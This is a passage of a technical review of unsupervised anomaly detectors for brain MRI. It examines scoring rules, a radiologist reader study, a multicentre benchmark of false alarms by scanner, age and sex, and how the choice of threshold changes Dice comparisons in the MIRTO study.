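AutoDDPM found 93% of the abnormalities, but its average F1 was only 41.53%. The gap comes from the study's counting rules, which are those of *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced RA. That paper used a threshold that produced at most 5% false positives on the 30 healthy test scans, and it counted an abnormality as found if the detector flagged at least 10% of the pixels in the expert's box.

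This rule is lenient because a box around an irregular lesion also contains healthy tissue, and false alarms there count towards the 10%. It is most lenient for small boxes. A detector that flagged 5% of all pixels at random would be credited with finding a lesion in a ten-pixel box 40% of the time, but in a 200-pixel box well under 1% of the time.

False alarms enter only through the F1 score. For each abnormality, the program adds up the anomaly scores of the flagged pixels in healthy tissue and divides by the total for the flagged pixels inside the box. Call this ratio k. An abnormality that the detector finds has a precision of 1/(1 + k) and a recall of 1, so

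F1 = 2 / (2 + k)

and a missed one has an F1 of 0. In the 2023 paper's worked example, the totals are 13.95 outside the box and 3.16 inside. The paper rounds the ratio to 4, which gives an F1 of 33%.

AutoDDPM's average of 41.53% counts the 12 abnormalities it missed as zeros. For the 159 it found, the average was about 45%, which corresponds to k = 2.5. When AutoDDPM found an abnormality, it therefore typically assigned two and a half times as much anomaly score to healthy tissue as to the box. By the same calculation, k is about 4.5 for patched diffusion and 2.2 for RA. Patched diffusion found 11 more abnormalities than RA but raised about twice as many false alarms for each one it found.

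Some of these alarms are not real errors. In the worked example, most of the flagged tissue outside the box lay just beyond its edges or on an unlabelled artefact. However, the threshold allows many false alarms in healthy people. If the 5% limit refers to brain pixels, a slice with 5,000 of them may contain 250 false-positive pixels, more than three times the area of the largest stroke the study classed as small.

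The figure of 159 out of 171 also covers only the middle slice of each brain. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, a later paper on checking scans for radiotherapy, mentions both the box rule and the single slice when it cites the result.

### Sixteen radiologists, 180 images each

Thirteen of the 16 radiologists were residents, and three were experienced and board-certified. Each saw 180 images in random order: 30 real scans without disease and 30 reconstructions from each of five detectors (AutoDDPM, RA, patched diffusion, AnoDDPM and a masked autoencoder). Half of each detector's images came from ATLAS and half from FastMRI+. The radiologists rated every image from 1 to 5 on how real it looked, how good its quality was, and how healthy the brain looked.

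Real scans scored only slightly higher for realness than the reconstructions. AutoDDPM's images often passed as real, with ratings of 3 or more, which is not very surprising because most of an AutoDDPM image is the patient's own scan. RA's images looked about as healthy as the real scans, but Bercea and colleagues concluded that AutoDDPM and patched diffusion need to produce healthy tissue better, especially in place of large lesions.

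The radiologists did not agree closely. They consistently gave the masked autoencoder the lowest realness ratings, but their ratings of the other four detectors varied, and some radiologists rated certain reconstructions as more realistic than the real scans. The three experienced radiologists distinguished real from generated images more clearly than the residents did. Health ratings varied even for real scans without disease, so even a perfect image would not have received a perfect health score.

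RQI correlated very strongly with the ratings of realness and quality, and AHI correlated positively but less strongly with the ratings of health. The study collected thousands of ratings, but RQI and AHI each have only one value per detector, so the correlations presumably use five or six points. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

RA and AutoDDPM illustrate the problem best. The radiologists gave RA strong health ratings, but its AHI was only 0.16, compared with 0.49 for AutoDDPM. Bercea and colleagues explain that the FID also responds to the variety of the images and to differences between datasets. RA's brains looked healthy but too similar to one another. This is a different fault from looking unhealthy, but it still matters for a detector because patients' brains vary.

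### A convincing image can show the wrong brain

The radiologists' ratings and the AHI do not measure whether a reconstruction is faithful to a particular patient. The radiologists rated how real and how healthy each image looked, and the AHI depends only on the collection of images as a whole. If a program swapped two patients' reconstructions, neither the ratings nor the AHI would change, but the anomaly maps would be useless, with false alarms wherever the two brains differ.

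RQI and CACI compare each reconstruction with its own scan, but RQI covers only healthy people, and CACI was the only measure the radiologists could not check. A radiologist has to see the scan and the reconstruction side by side to judge whether the model kept the healthy tissue and corrected the lesion. Seeing the pair would also reveal which image the model had made, and the realness ratings depended on hiding that. A separate session with labelled pairs would have solved the problem. Without one, the study lacks expert ratings for CACI, which comes closest of the three measures to describing both content drift and lesion copying.

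Simulated lesions allow a direct test of faithfulness. In the 2023 paper, Bercea and colleagues added bright, dark and medium-grey ellipses to 30 healthy scans, then measured the error of each reconstruction against the original tissue. Lower errors and higher AUPRC are better:

| Model | Squared error under the lesion | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 17.6 | 5.8 |
| Variational autoencoder | 4.4 | 24.2 |
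| Denoising autoencoder | 25.8 | 57.9 |
| RA | 3.1 | 73.7 |

RA was best at both reconstruction and detection, which fits the argument that good reconstructions lead to good detection. The denoising autoencoder does not fit this argument, because it came second in detection even though its reconstructions were the least faithful of the four. According to the paper, it filled the lesions with structures that resembled its training noise. These structures were wrong, but they differed enough from the lesions to leave a large residual. A clinic could use such a detector's anomaly map, but should not present its reconstruction as a picture of the patient's healthy brain.

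*Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) expresses the comparison as a ratio of two errors. One comes from reconstructing a scan with a simulated lesion, and the other from reconstructing the same person's healthy scan. Both are measured against the true healthy scan. A ratio close to 1 means the lesion did not spoil the reconstruction. Unlike CACI, this test penalises a model that replaces the lesion with the wrong tissue, but a blurry model can still get a good ratio because both its errors are large.

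### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Among the 14 detectors, those that scored higher on the three measures also detected anomalies better. CACI alone predicted detection performance well, and the three measures together predicted it better. Mahé and colleagues recommend judging detectors on both the healthy images they reconstruct and their detection results.

But the 14 detectors differ in much more than reconstruction quality. One important difference is how they turn a reconstruction into an anomaly map. In the 2023 paper, RA found 105 of the 171 abnormalities with a plain residual, at an F1 of 14.4%. With the same reconstructions, it found 147 at an F1 of 37.9% after the contrast was evened out and the residual was multiplied by LPIPS. RQI, AHI and CACI would be identical in both cases, so they cannot explain the improvement.

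The pattern does not hold within groups of similar detectors either. Among the five weakest, better image quality was associated with worse detection, probably because the sharper models copied more of the lesions. Among the five strongest, those with a higher AHI had lower Dice scores on large strokes. Bercea and colleagues suggest that the expert outlines of large strokes include some healthy tissue, so a model that changes only the diseased part gets a lower overlap. That may be true, but a simpler explanation for AutoDDPM, based on their own reader study, is that it does not fully replace large lesions.

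Wan and colleagues later applied the three measures to four detectors. These are their results on tumours in FLAIR scans from BraTS, with the Dice threshold set on healthy images. The f-AnoGAN detector was trained to generate realistic images against a second network, which was trained to tell them from real ones.

| Detector | RQI | AHI | CACI | Dice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 47.1 |
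| f-AnoGAN | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 28.5 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 65.0 |
| Wan and colleagues' detector | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 76.3 |

The two diffusion detectors did best on every measure. Although f-AnoGAN beat the variational autoencoder on RQI and CACI, it was much worse at finding tumours, perhaps because blurry reconstructions work well for FLAIR images. On strokes in ATLAS, AutoDDPM had a slightly higher RQI than Wan and colleagues' detector (0.87 compared with 0.84), but a much lower Dice score (19.9% compared with 54.7%). A detector can therefore have a high RQI and still detect lesions poorly, even if it does not simply copy its input.

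Bercea did the ranking on FastMRI+ and was also the lead developer of four of the ranked methods. These were AutoDDPM, PHANES, RA and MorphAEus (another autoencoder), which came first, second, fourth and sixth. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own methods, and they may choose measures that reward what those methods were designed to do. Wan and colleagues, who had no part in AutoDDPM, found AHI values of 0.43 to 0.48 for it on three datasets, close to the original 0.49. The reconstruction scores therefore seem to hold up when other researchers test the method. The detection ranking is less secure, since AutoDDPM did poorly on strokes both in this comparison and in the tests of VariaFlow.

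Finally, some of the labels were doubtful. A single neuroradiologist with two years in practice marked the brain scans, according to *fastMRI+, Clinical pathology annotations for knee and brain*. Bercea and colleagues found that better reconstruction scores went with worse detection of sinus opacification (sinuses that look cloudy on the scan), so they asked an expert to look at the two cases again. The expert saw no clear sign of disease in either. The autoencoder, the worst detector in the study, was credited with detecting both, probably because it raised false alarms near the skull. Experts also could not see some of the five white matter lesions, often because the patient had moved during the scan, but AutoDDPM's total of 159 includes all five.

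## A multicentre brain MRI benchmark: errors by lesion size, scanner, age and sex

Test sets for these detectors typically contain only one type of lesion, and some studies use just one to four slices from the middle of each brain. Using only central slices can raise scores substantially, as Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues note in *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI* (2026). In December 2025, Frotscher and colleagues published a benchmark that covers whole brains, four diseases and 1,061 healthy people. The best detectors did fairly well on large, bright tumours but poorly on small lesions, and every detector raised more false alarms in men and in older people.

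### Eight detectors and one training set

The training data were 2,976 T1 and 2,972 T2 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, taken on six scanners. Each detector had a separate model for each contrast. Frotscher and colleagues set aside 92 patients for validation, about 10% of each disease collection, and used them to choose settings, training checkpoints and thresholds. They report a test set of 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans, but these totals seem to include the validation patients. The T1 results cover 1,068 patients as well as the healthy people.

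The paper mentions six detectors in one place but reports results for eight. Four of them reconstruct the image:

- RIAD hides random blocks of the image, fills them in from the rest, and repeats this with blocks of several sizes.
- IterMask rebuilds the scan from its fine detail alone, then repeatedly shrinks a mask around the tissue that it reconstructs badly.
- ANDi is the diffusion detector that trains on pyramidal noise and combines errors from many noise levels.
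- DISYRE learns to undo synthetic lesions. The benchmark used its second version, from Naval Marimont, Siomos and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembled Cold-Diffusion Restorations for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, which varies the shape, texture and brightness of those lesions independently.

The other four are feature-based. They compare features that a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, extracts from the scan:

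- FAE reconstructs the features with an autoencoder and compares the two versions by structural similarity (SSIM).
- UniAD reconstructs them with a transformer that ignores each position's immediate neighbours, which makes copying harder.
- RD, short for Reverse Distillation, trains a second network to reproduce the first network's features from a compressed code.
- PatchCore stores features from 92 healthy scans and measures how far each part of a new scan is from its closest match.

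The benchmark did not include AutoDDPM, THOR or the conditioned diffusion models, so its conclusions about diffusion-inspired methods are based on ANDi and DISYRE, which doesn't add random noise to the scan.

### Scores by disease and contrast

The table gives the average Dice score per patient, at the threshold chosen on the validation patients and after median filtering. The stroke results cover only the scanners that also supplied training data.

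| Detector | Tumours, T1 | Tumours, T2 | Strokes, T1 | Multiple sclerosis, T1 | Multiple sclerosis, T2 | White matter spots, T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISYRE | 0.264 | 0.645 | 0.432 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.109 |
| ANDi | 0.232 | 0.425 | 0.281 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| IterMask | 0.297 | 0.257 | 0.113 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| RIAD | 0.161 | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| FAE | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.183 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
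| UniAD | 0.239 | 0.381 | 0.178 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| RD | 0.231 | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| PatchCore | 0.321 | 0.372 | 0.148 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.049 |

Frotscher and colleagues give the range of scores as about 0.03 to 0.65, although the lowest here are 0.015. DISYRE scored highest in every column except tumours on T1, where FAE was well ahead. Many tumours blend in with the surrounding tissue on T1, so a detector that compares patterns may do better there than one that compares brightness.

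The paper concludes that reconstruction-based methods performed best at segmentation. This is true of DISYRE and, to a lesser extent, ANDi, but RIAD and IterMask had the two lowest scores on T2 tumours. The benchmark has no brightness baseline. In the cDDPM paper, a plain brightness threshold reached a best-case Dice of 0.303 on T2 tumours from a later edition of BraTS, higher than RIAD, IterMask or RD scored in this benchmark.

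Part of DISYRE's lead may come from its data preparation. It trains on scans with random stretching, mirroring and brightness changes, and its Dice score on the validation patients dropped when Frotscher and colleagues removed these steps. They didn't try the same steps with the other detectors.

The feature-based detectors were especially weak on small lesions, probably because their feature maps are coarse. UniAD reduces a 224×224-pixel slice to a 14×14 grid, so each cell covers 16×16 pixels. At one millimetre per pixel, a lesion 5 mm across covers about 20 pixels, or 8% of a cell. FAE's cells cover only 4×4 pixels, but it did no better than UniAD on multiple sclerosis, so resolution cannot be the only problem. Dice is also a harsher measure for small lesions.

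### Why an earlier benchmark favoured features

Two years earlier, Lagogiannis, Meissen and colleagues (2023) compared 13 methods on brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal photographs in *Unsupervised Pathology Detection*, and the feature-based methods did best. Frotscher and colleagues think that reconstruction methods have since improved faster. DISYRE and ANDi are newer than the methods in that comparison, but part of the reversal comes from RD scoring lower in the new benchmark. Its AUPRC on T2 tumours was 0.47 in the earlier benchmark and 0.25 in the new one, while FAE's hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.52.

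DISYRE's own results also differ between studies. Naval Marimont and colleagues trained it on 603 healthy scans and tested it on the same edition of BraTS:

| DISYRE, second version | Best-case Dice, T1 | AUPRC, T1 | Best-case Dice, T2 | AUPRC, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Benchmark | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DISYRE did slightly worse on T2 and much worse on T1 than it had originally, despite almost five times as many training scans. The benchmark used a different network inside DISYRE and prepared the scans differently, but nobody has tested which change mattered. Frotscher and colleagues invited the original developers to review their code, but acknowledge that some detectors may still have had poor settings. FAE's first place on T1 tumours is uncertain because DISYRE's original score of 0.51 would have beaten FAE's 0.44. There is less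 reason to suspect favouritism, because the benchmark's first author developed ANDi, which scored lower than DISYRE on every disease.

### Thresholds fixed before the test

For large lesions, choosing the threshold on the validation patients instead of the test data made little difference. On T2 tumours, it lowered DISYRE's Dice score from 0.646 to 0.645 and ANDi's from 0.453 to 0.425.

The choice of threshold mattered more for small lesions. On multiple sclerosis in T2, PatchCore's Dice fell from a best case of 0.058 to 0.015 at the validation threshold, and DISYRE's fell from 0.205 to 0.172. Each detector used one threshold per contrast, chosen to give the best average Dice across all the validation patients. Judging by the sizes of the collections, about 78 of these 92 patients had tumours or strokes and only 14 had multiple sclerosis or white matter spots, so the threshold favoured large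 lesions.

Frotscher and colleagues also chose the thresholds on unfiltered anomaly maps and applied them to filtered ones. Filtering raised ANDi's score from 0.183 to 0.281 on stroke images from familiar scanners, but lowered DISYRE's from 0.197 to 0.172 on multiple sclerosis in T2 images.

These thresholds are more realistic than best-case ones, but they still depend on labelled patients from the same collections and with the same diseases as the test set. A clinic that wants to find unexpected diseases would not have labelled examples of them.

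### False alarms in healthy people

Most brains scanned in screening are healthy, so Frotscher and colleagues applied the same thresholds to three groups of healthy volunteers. One group, TCP, was scanned on a scanner familiar from the training data. The other two came from FCON, a collection from many hospitals, and differ from each other in magnet strength, measured in tesla (T). The table gives the percentage of healthy voxels that each detector flagged on T1 scans.

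| Detector | TCP (92 people) | FCON, 3T (105 people) | FCON, 1.5T (139 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISYRE | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ANDi | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| PatchCore | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.84 |
| FAE | 0.22 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| UniAD | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| RD | 1.29 | 3.16 | 7.95 |
| IterMask | 1.71 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| RIAD | 8.30 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

If these rates count only brain tissue, PatchCore flagged about 22 cm³ of a 1,200 cm³ brain in the 1.5T group, and DISYRE flagged about 1 cm³. PatchCore had the fewest false alarms on the familiar scanner, but its rate was more than 50 times as high on the 1.5T scans. A threshold that produces few false alarms at one hospital can therefore produce too many to be useful at another.

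Frotscher and colleagues attribute the high rates on 1.5T scans to poorer image quality and to the small number of such scans in the training data. This explanation would fit six of the detectors, but DISYRE and ANDi, the two with the best overall results, flagged more tissue on the 3T scans. The groups also consisted of different people from different cities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of field strength.

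### Age and sex

To study age and sex, Frotscher and colleagues used 725 healthy people from a project on ageing. The false-positive rate rose with age for all eight detectors. Among tumour patients, however, the Dice score was unrelated to age for every detector except UniAD, which did worse on older patients.

The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that the detectors mistake normal ageing for disease. Behrendt and colleagues point out that enlarged ventricles and white matter spots are common in older people but may be signs of disease in younger ones. A detector that isn't given the patient's age can't make this distinction. In addition, nearly 60% of the training scans came from two projects on children, adolescents and young adults.

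But the benchmark measured only how much tissue the detectors flagged, not whether it lay around the ventricles, in white matter spots or somewhere else. Some of the older volunteers may have had undiagnosed abnormalities, and older people may also move more in the scanner. According to the paper, all 725 scans came from one scanner, so a change of scanner is an unlikely cause.

Every detector also flagged more healthy tissue in men than in women, on both contrasts. The table gives some of the T1 results. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

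| Detector | Men, % flagged | Women, % flagged | Increase in men | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISYRE | 0.138 | 0.101 | 37% | 0.13 |
| ANDi | 0.115 | 0.077 | 50% | 0.22 |
| PatchCore | 0.166 | 0.110 | 51% | 0.10 |
| FAE | 1.05 | 0.60 | 76% | 0.77 |
| RIAD | 14.1 | 12.5 | 13% | 0.58 |

Frotscher and colleagues conclude from Cohen's d that the best detectors were among the least biased. The relative difference between men and women gives a different result, because d also depends on how much a detector's false-alarm rate varies from person to person. Men had only 13% more false alarms than women with RIAD, whose rate varied little, and 51% more with PatchCore, whose rate varied enormously, yet RIAD had a large d and PatchCore a small one. In absolute terms, DISYRE raised the fewest extra false alarms in men on T1, but a man could still expect over a third more flagged tissue than a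 woman.

The cause is unknown, and the test did not adjust for age or brain size when comparing the two groups. Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, trained a variational autoencoder on 434 scans of healthy white women and found larger residuals in men. The residuals were related to age and to the volume of the brain and ventricles, but they remained larger in men even where the two sexes overlapped on these measures. That study's training data contained no men, whereas the benchmark's models were trained on both sexes and still showed a difference.

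The same experiment shows how this bias can make a detector look better than it is. When Bercea and colleagues compared men who had Alzheimer's disease with healthy women, the AUROC was 0.87, but it was only 0.62 when they compared the same men with healthy men. Most of the apparent success came from distinguishing men from women. The same error can occur with scanners or age groups when a test takes its patients and healthy people from different sources.

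### Lesion size and unfamiliar scanners

The stroke collection, ATLAS, allowed a more careful test of scanner effects because it includes scans from scanners that were in the training data and from others that were not. Frotscher and colleagues put patients with no scanner information in a third group, which happened to have mostly small lesions. In this group, DISYRE scored 0.191, ANDi 0.118 and the feature-based detectors less than 0.05.

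These are the results for the other two groups, with Dice at the validation threshold:

| Detector | Dice, familiar scanners | Dice, unfamiliar scanners | AUPRC, familiar scanners | AUPRC, unfamiliar scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISYRE | 0.432 | 0.384 | 0.616 | 0.500 |
| ANDi | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| FAE | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.287 | 0.110 |
| UniAD | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.125 |
| RD | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.090 |
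| PatchCore | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.322 | 0.131 |

The averages are not a fair comparison because the patients from unfamiliar scanners had relatively few small lesions. Frotscher and colleagues therefore divided the patients into four bands by total lesion volume and compared familiar and unfamiliar scanners within each band. In the quarter of patients with the most lesion tissue, DISYRE, ANDi and IterMask had significantly different Dice scores on the two kinds of scanner, and they report marked drops for the leading detectors. UniAD, RD and PatchCore showed no significant difference in any band. FAE was the only feature-based detector to lose accuracy, and it did so in the two middle bands.

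Lesion volume mattered more than the scanner. When the researchers tested both factors together, volume affected all eight detectors, but the scanner affected only DISYRE and ANDi. For DISYRE alone, the scanner's effect also depended significantly on lesion volume. The researchers suggest that large lesions make detectors rely more on scanner-specific features, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that low scores have little room to fall. If an unfamiliar scanner lowers a detector's Dice score by a quarter, a score of 0.40 drops by 0.10, but a score of 0.04 drops by only 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation between patients.

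The same reasoning weakens the conclusion that feature-based detectors are more robust. Their Dice scores were low on familiar scanners too, and even after its drop, DISYRE scored more than twice as high as the best of them. On unfamiliar scanners, AUPRC fell by about 60% for FAE and PatchCore and by 19% for DISYRE. The benchmark computes AUPRC by ranking the voxels of all patients together, so it falls if some scanners raise the scores of healthy tissue throughout the brain. PatchCore's many false alarms in the FCON volunteers suggest that this can happen.

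Comparing features may still have some advantage over comparing pixels, because a pixel residual changes whenever a scanner makes healthy tissue brighter or darker, while a network trained on photographs probably responds more to patterns than to exact brightness. Frotscher and colleagues suspect that FAE is less robust than the others because it compares large feature maps much like images.

A new make of scanner doesn't always reduce accuracy. Bercea and colleagues trained only on Siemens scans, then compared patients who had Alzheimer's disease with healthy people, testing each make separately. The AUROC was 0.65 on Siemens, 0.55 on Philips and 0.65 on GE scanners.

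### How much more healthy data helped

To test the effect of training-set size, Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on 92 healthy T1 scans, 3% of the full set of 2,976. They left out RIAD because its training was unstable. The average Dice score on the validation patients was almost the same as with the full set for every detector except UniAD. False alarms in the TCP volunteers changed noticeably only for UniAD and IterMask.

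The result for PatchCore is uninformative because it also stored features from only 92 scans in the main benchmark. For the other methods, 92 scans still provide about 14,000 slices, which may be enough to learn what a typical healthy brain looks like. More healthy scans cannot teach a detector which differences from a typical brain are disease. Frotscher and colleagues conclude that the methods, not a shortage of data, limit performance.

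The experiment supports this only for conditions close to the training data. The false-alarm test used a familiar scanner, and the researchers did not repeat the tests on FCON or on older people, where a larger and more varied training set should help most. They also chose each detector's best checkpoint using the validation patients, which could hide some of the disadvantage of a small training set.

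Longer training didn't reliably help either. Many detectors found lesions best before training had finished. ANDi's best checkpoint, for example, came after 30,000 of 100,000 steps. For two of the reconstruction-based detectors and all the feature-based ones, improving at the training task did not generally improve detection. The researchers needed labelled lesions to tell when to stop.

### Lesion-free slices from patients

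Healthy volunteers and patients are usually scanned on different machines. Many studies avoid this mismatch by training on slices of patients' brains that contain no outlined lesion. Frotscher and colleagues argue that these slices hardly count as healthy. Swelling, displaced tissue and treatment effects can extend into them. A detector trained on these slices may learn to treat such changes as normal and then miss them.

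The practice can also inflate results. The training slices come from the same scanners as the test patients and were prepared the same way, so the detector isn't tested on the domain shift it would face at a new hospital. This affects several results described earlier. Cai and colleagues trained on tumour-free slices from BraTS, and THOR and VariaFlow were trained partly on lesion-free slices from ATLAS. Their comparisons between detectors can still be fair, because every detector had the same advantage, but the scores are probably higher than they would be at a new hospital. AutoDDPM's healthy test images also came from stroke patients, so its measure of content drift may include tissue that wasn't healthy.

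Another example is ANDi, which Frotscher and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it on tumour-free BraTS slices and reached a best-case Dice of 0.781 on tumours. In the benchmark, after training on healthy volunteers, ANDi reached 0.453 on T2 and 0.265 on T1. The change of training data does not explain the whole drop, because the earlier model received four contrasts, including FLAIR, and Frotscher and colleagues found that FLAIR brightness alone scored 0.726.

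The multiple sclerosis results also suggest that the MRI contrasts affected performance. In 2023, ANDi had best-case Dice scores of 0.311 and 0.347 on two groups of patients. In the benchmark, it scored 0.143 on T1 and 0.128 on T2 for most of the same patients. Neither version had trained on slices from these patients, so the 2023 version did not benefit from familiar scanners. However, Frotscher and colleagues had adjusted the brightness of the multiple sclerosis scans in 2023 to match a BraTS scan.

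No study in this comparison isolates the effect of lesion-free slices. Frotscher and colleagues cite Bercea and colleagues to support their criticism, but the cited work examined sex, race and scanners, not slices. *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities* (2025) reports a Dice score of 0.270 on strokes for a model trained on ATLAS and 0.366 for one trained on IXI's healthy volunteers. The paper attributes the difference to IXI's larger and more varied set of images, so it may not be due to hidden disease in the ATLAS scans. A direct test would train the same detector once on slices from healthy people and once on an equal number of lesion-free slices from patients, all scanned on the same machine.

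## The MIRTO study: how thresholds and scoring rules change measured reliability

Most studies of these detectors choose the threshold on the test set, which Frotscher and colleagues warn can inflate the scores. The threshold is one of many choices made in turning an anomaly map into a published score. In MIRTO, the October 2026 study that also compared detectors with plain T2 brightness, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee measured how much these choices matter. They took the anomaly maps of four detectors, counted the missed lesions and false alarms in each patient, and scored the same maps in thousands of ways.

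### Four detectors and 312 patients

All four detectors were trained on healthy T2 scans from two of the IXI hospitals. The test set was the whole-brain T2 scans of 312 glioma patients from BraTS 2020, and another 24 patients made up the validation set. The tumours were large, with a median volume of 92 cm³ including surrounding swelling.

Three of the detectors score residuals. cDDPM is the diffusion model that receives a short description of the brightness of the patient's scan. UCCD, by Patrício and colleagues, is the related model with an encoder that learns to ignore artificial damage. In their own tests, adding this encoder to three existing diffusion models barely changed the Dice score on tumours. With patched diffusion, for example, the score went from 0.495 to 0.494.

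The third residual model is REFLECT, from *Reflect* (Beizaee, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2025). Like VariaFlow, it uses flow matching, but it starts from a damaged scan instead of pure noise. In training, the program compresses a healthy slice into a small grid of numbers and damages up to four irregular regions of the grid by mixing in random noise or pieces of texture photographs. The network learns the direction from the damaged grid to the healthy one. At test time, the program treats the patient's compressed scan as a damaged one and corrects it in a single step. The anomaly map averages two differences, one between the original and corrected grids and one between the original and corrected images.

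The fourth detector, AnomalyDINO, makes no reconstruction and compares each patch of a new scan with stored patches from 50 healthy ones.

REFLECT's scores show how much the design of a test can matter. Beizaee and colleagues reported a best-case Dice of about 0.80 on T2 tumours, while MIRTO measured 0.497. The threshold explains only a small part of this gap, because the best possible threshold for each patient would have raised MIRTO's figure only to 0.580. Much of the rest probably arose because the original test used only the slice with the most prominent tumour from each patient, and the model had trained on lesion-free slices from BraTS itself.

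Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee call all their inference exploratory because they developed their protocol on the same 312 patients they used to test their hypotheses. They also trained only one model per method on each set of healthy scans, so small differences between detectors could come from chance in training.

### Which tumours the detectors found

For each detector, the researchers looked for the threshold with the highest average Dice on the 24 validation patients that kept the average false-positive volume at or below 20 cm³. They also required lesion sensitivity to stay within three percentage points of the highest sensitivity possible under that limit.

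A lesion in this study is a connected region of at least 50 mm³. It counts as found if the detector marks a region that overlaps it by at least 10%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. Each marked region can match only one lesion. Small lesions are those under about 17.4 cm³, the cut-off for the smallest third in the validation set.

| Detector | Large lesions found (of 307) | Small lesions found (of 165) | Missed, but scored above normal tissue | Missed, no raised score | Flagged, but with too little overlap |
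|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 281 | 6 | 135 | 15 | 35 |
| UCCD | 306 | 12 | 123 | 17 | 14 |
| cDDPM | 302 | 12 | 137 | 9 | 12 |
| AnomalyDINO | 97 | 2 | 170 | 14 | 189 |

The three residual models found between 91.5% and 99.7% of the large lesions, but at most 12 of the 165 small ones. A round lesion of 17.4 cm³ is about 3.2 cm across, so "small" here includes lesions that a radiologist would be unlikely to miss. It also includes lesions less than 5 mm across, and the overall figures don't separate these from the larger ones.

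Many of the small lesions are probably separate pieces beside a larger tumour. The 312 patients had 472 lesions in total, and three quarters of the patients had a total tumour volume above 53 cm³. Missing such a piece is less serious than missing a patient's only tumour, since the detector will usually have flagged the larger tumour. But the result gives little reason to expect these detectors to find a tumour while it is still small.

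Running several detectors together would not help much. For each pair of residual models, both missed 81% to 94% of the lesions that at least one missed.

Most of the missed lesions scored above the median for the patient's healthy tissue, but half of all healthy voxels do too, so this is weak evidence that a lower threshold would help. When the researchers allowed a lower threshold by doubling the false-positive limit to 40 cm³, cDDPM still found 12 small lesions, and UCCD found 10, two fewer than before. A lower threshold can merge a small flagged region with its surroundings, so that the merged region no longer overlaps the lesion well enough to count.

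These misses barely lower the Dice score, because small lesions contain so few of the voxels. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee used the true outlines to calculate how much various ideal corrections would help. For the residual models, drawing perfect boundaries around the lesions already found would add 0.40 to 0.46 to the Dice score without detecting any more lesions.

### False-positive volume in individual patients

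The limit of 20 cm³ applied to the average over the validation patients. In the test patients, the false-positive volumes at the same thresholds were:

| Detector | Average (cm³) | Median (cm³) | 95th percentile (cm³) | Maximum (cm³) | Patients above 20 cm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT | 16.3 | 8.6 | 37 | 604 | 15.7% |
| UCCD | 18.9 | 8.9 | 64 | 307 | 29.8% |
| cDDPM | 12.9 | 3.0 | 57 | 221 | 21.5% |
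| AnomalyDINO | 17.5 | 10.1 | 60 | 210 | 27.2% |

Every detector stayed within the limit on average but exceeded it in 49 to 93 of the 312 patients, depending on the detector. In the worst case, REFLECT wrongly flagged 604 cm³, about half of a typical brain. Few patients had false-positive volumes near the averages, because a minority with very large volumes raises them. In half of the patients, for example, cDDPM flagged no more than 3 cm³ of healthy tissue.

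Even 20 cm³ is a generous allowance. It equals a ball 3.4 cm across, which is larger than any lesion in the "small" group.

MIRTO rescales each patient's anomaly map to run from 0 to 1, which probably contributes to the extreme cases. Suppose the threshold is 0.4. If the highest residual in a scan is 0.50, the detector flags residuals above 0.20, but if the highest is 0.20, it flags everything above 0.08. A scan without any strong residual can therefore have a lot of flagged tissue. Rescaling also makes the detector flag something in every scan, including those of healthy people. The study did not test other ways of scaling the maps.

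### A lead that came from the threshold

At the validation thresholds, UCCD had a higher Dice score than cDDPM, and the difference was statistically significant. But cDDPM's threshold had turned out stricter than intended, and it flagged less healthy tissue. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee therefore also compared the detectors at thresholds that gave each an average of 20 cm³ of false positives on the test patients themselves:

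| Detector | False positives at validation threshold (cm³) | Dice at validation threshold | Dice at 20 cm³ on test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCCD | 18.9 | 0.539 | 0.541 |
| cDDPM | 12.9 | 0.519 | 0.542 |

At equal false-positive volume, UCCD's lead disappeared. Moving to the new threshold raised its score by 0.002 and cDDPM's by 0.023. If g is this gain, then

lead at validation thresholds = lead at equal volume − (g_UCCD − g_cDDPM)

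which gives −0.001 − (0.002 − 0.023) = 0.020. The original lead came entirely from how well each threshold carried over from 24 patients to 312, a property that the researchers call threshold transfer. The anomaly maps themselves were equally good by this measure.

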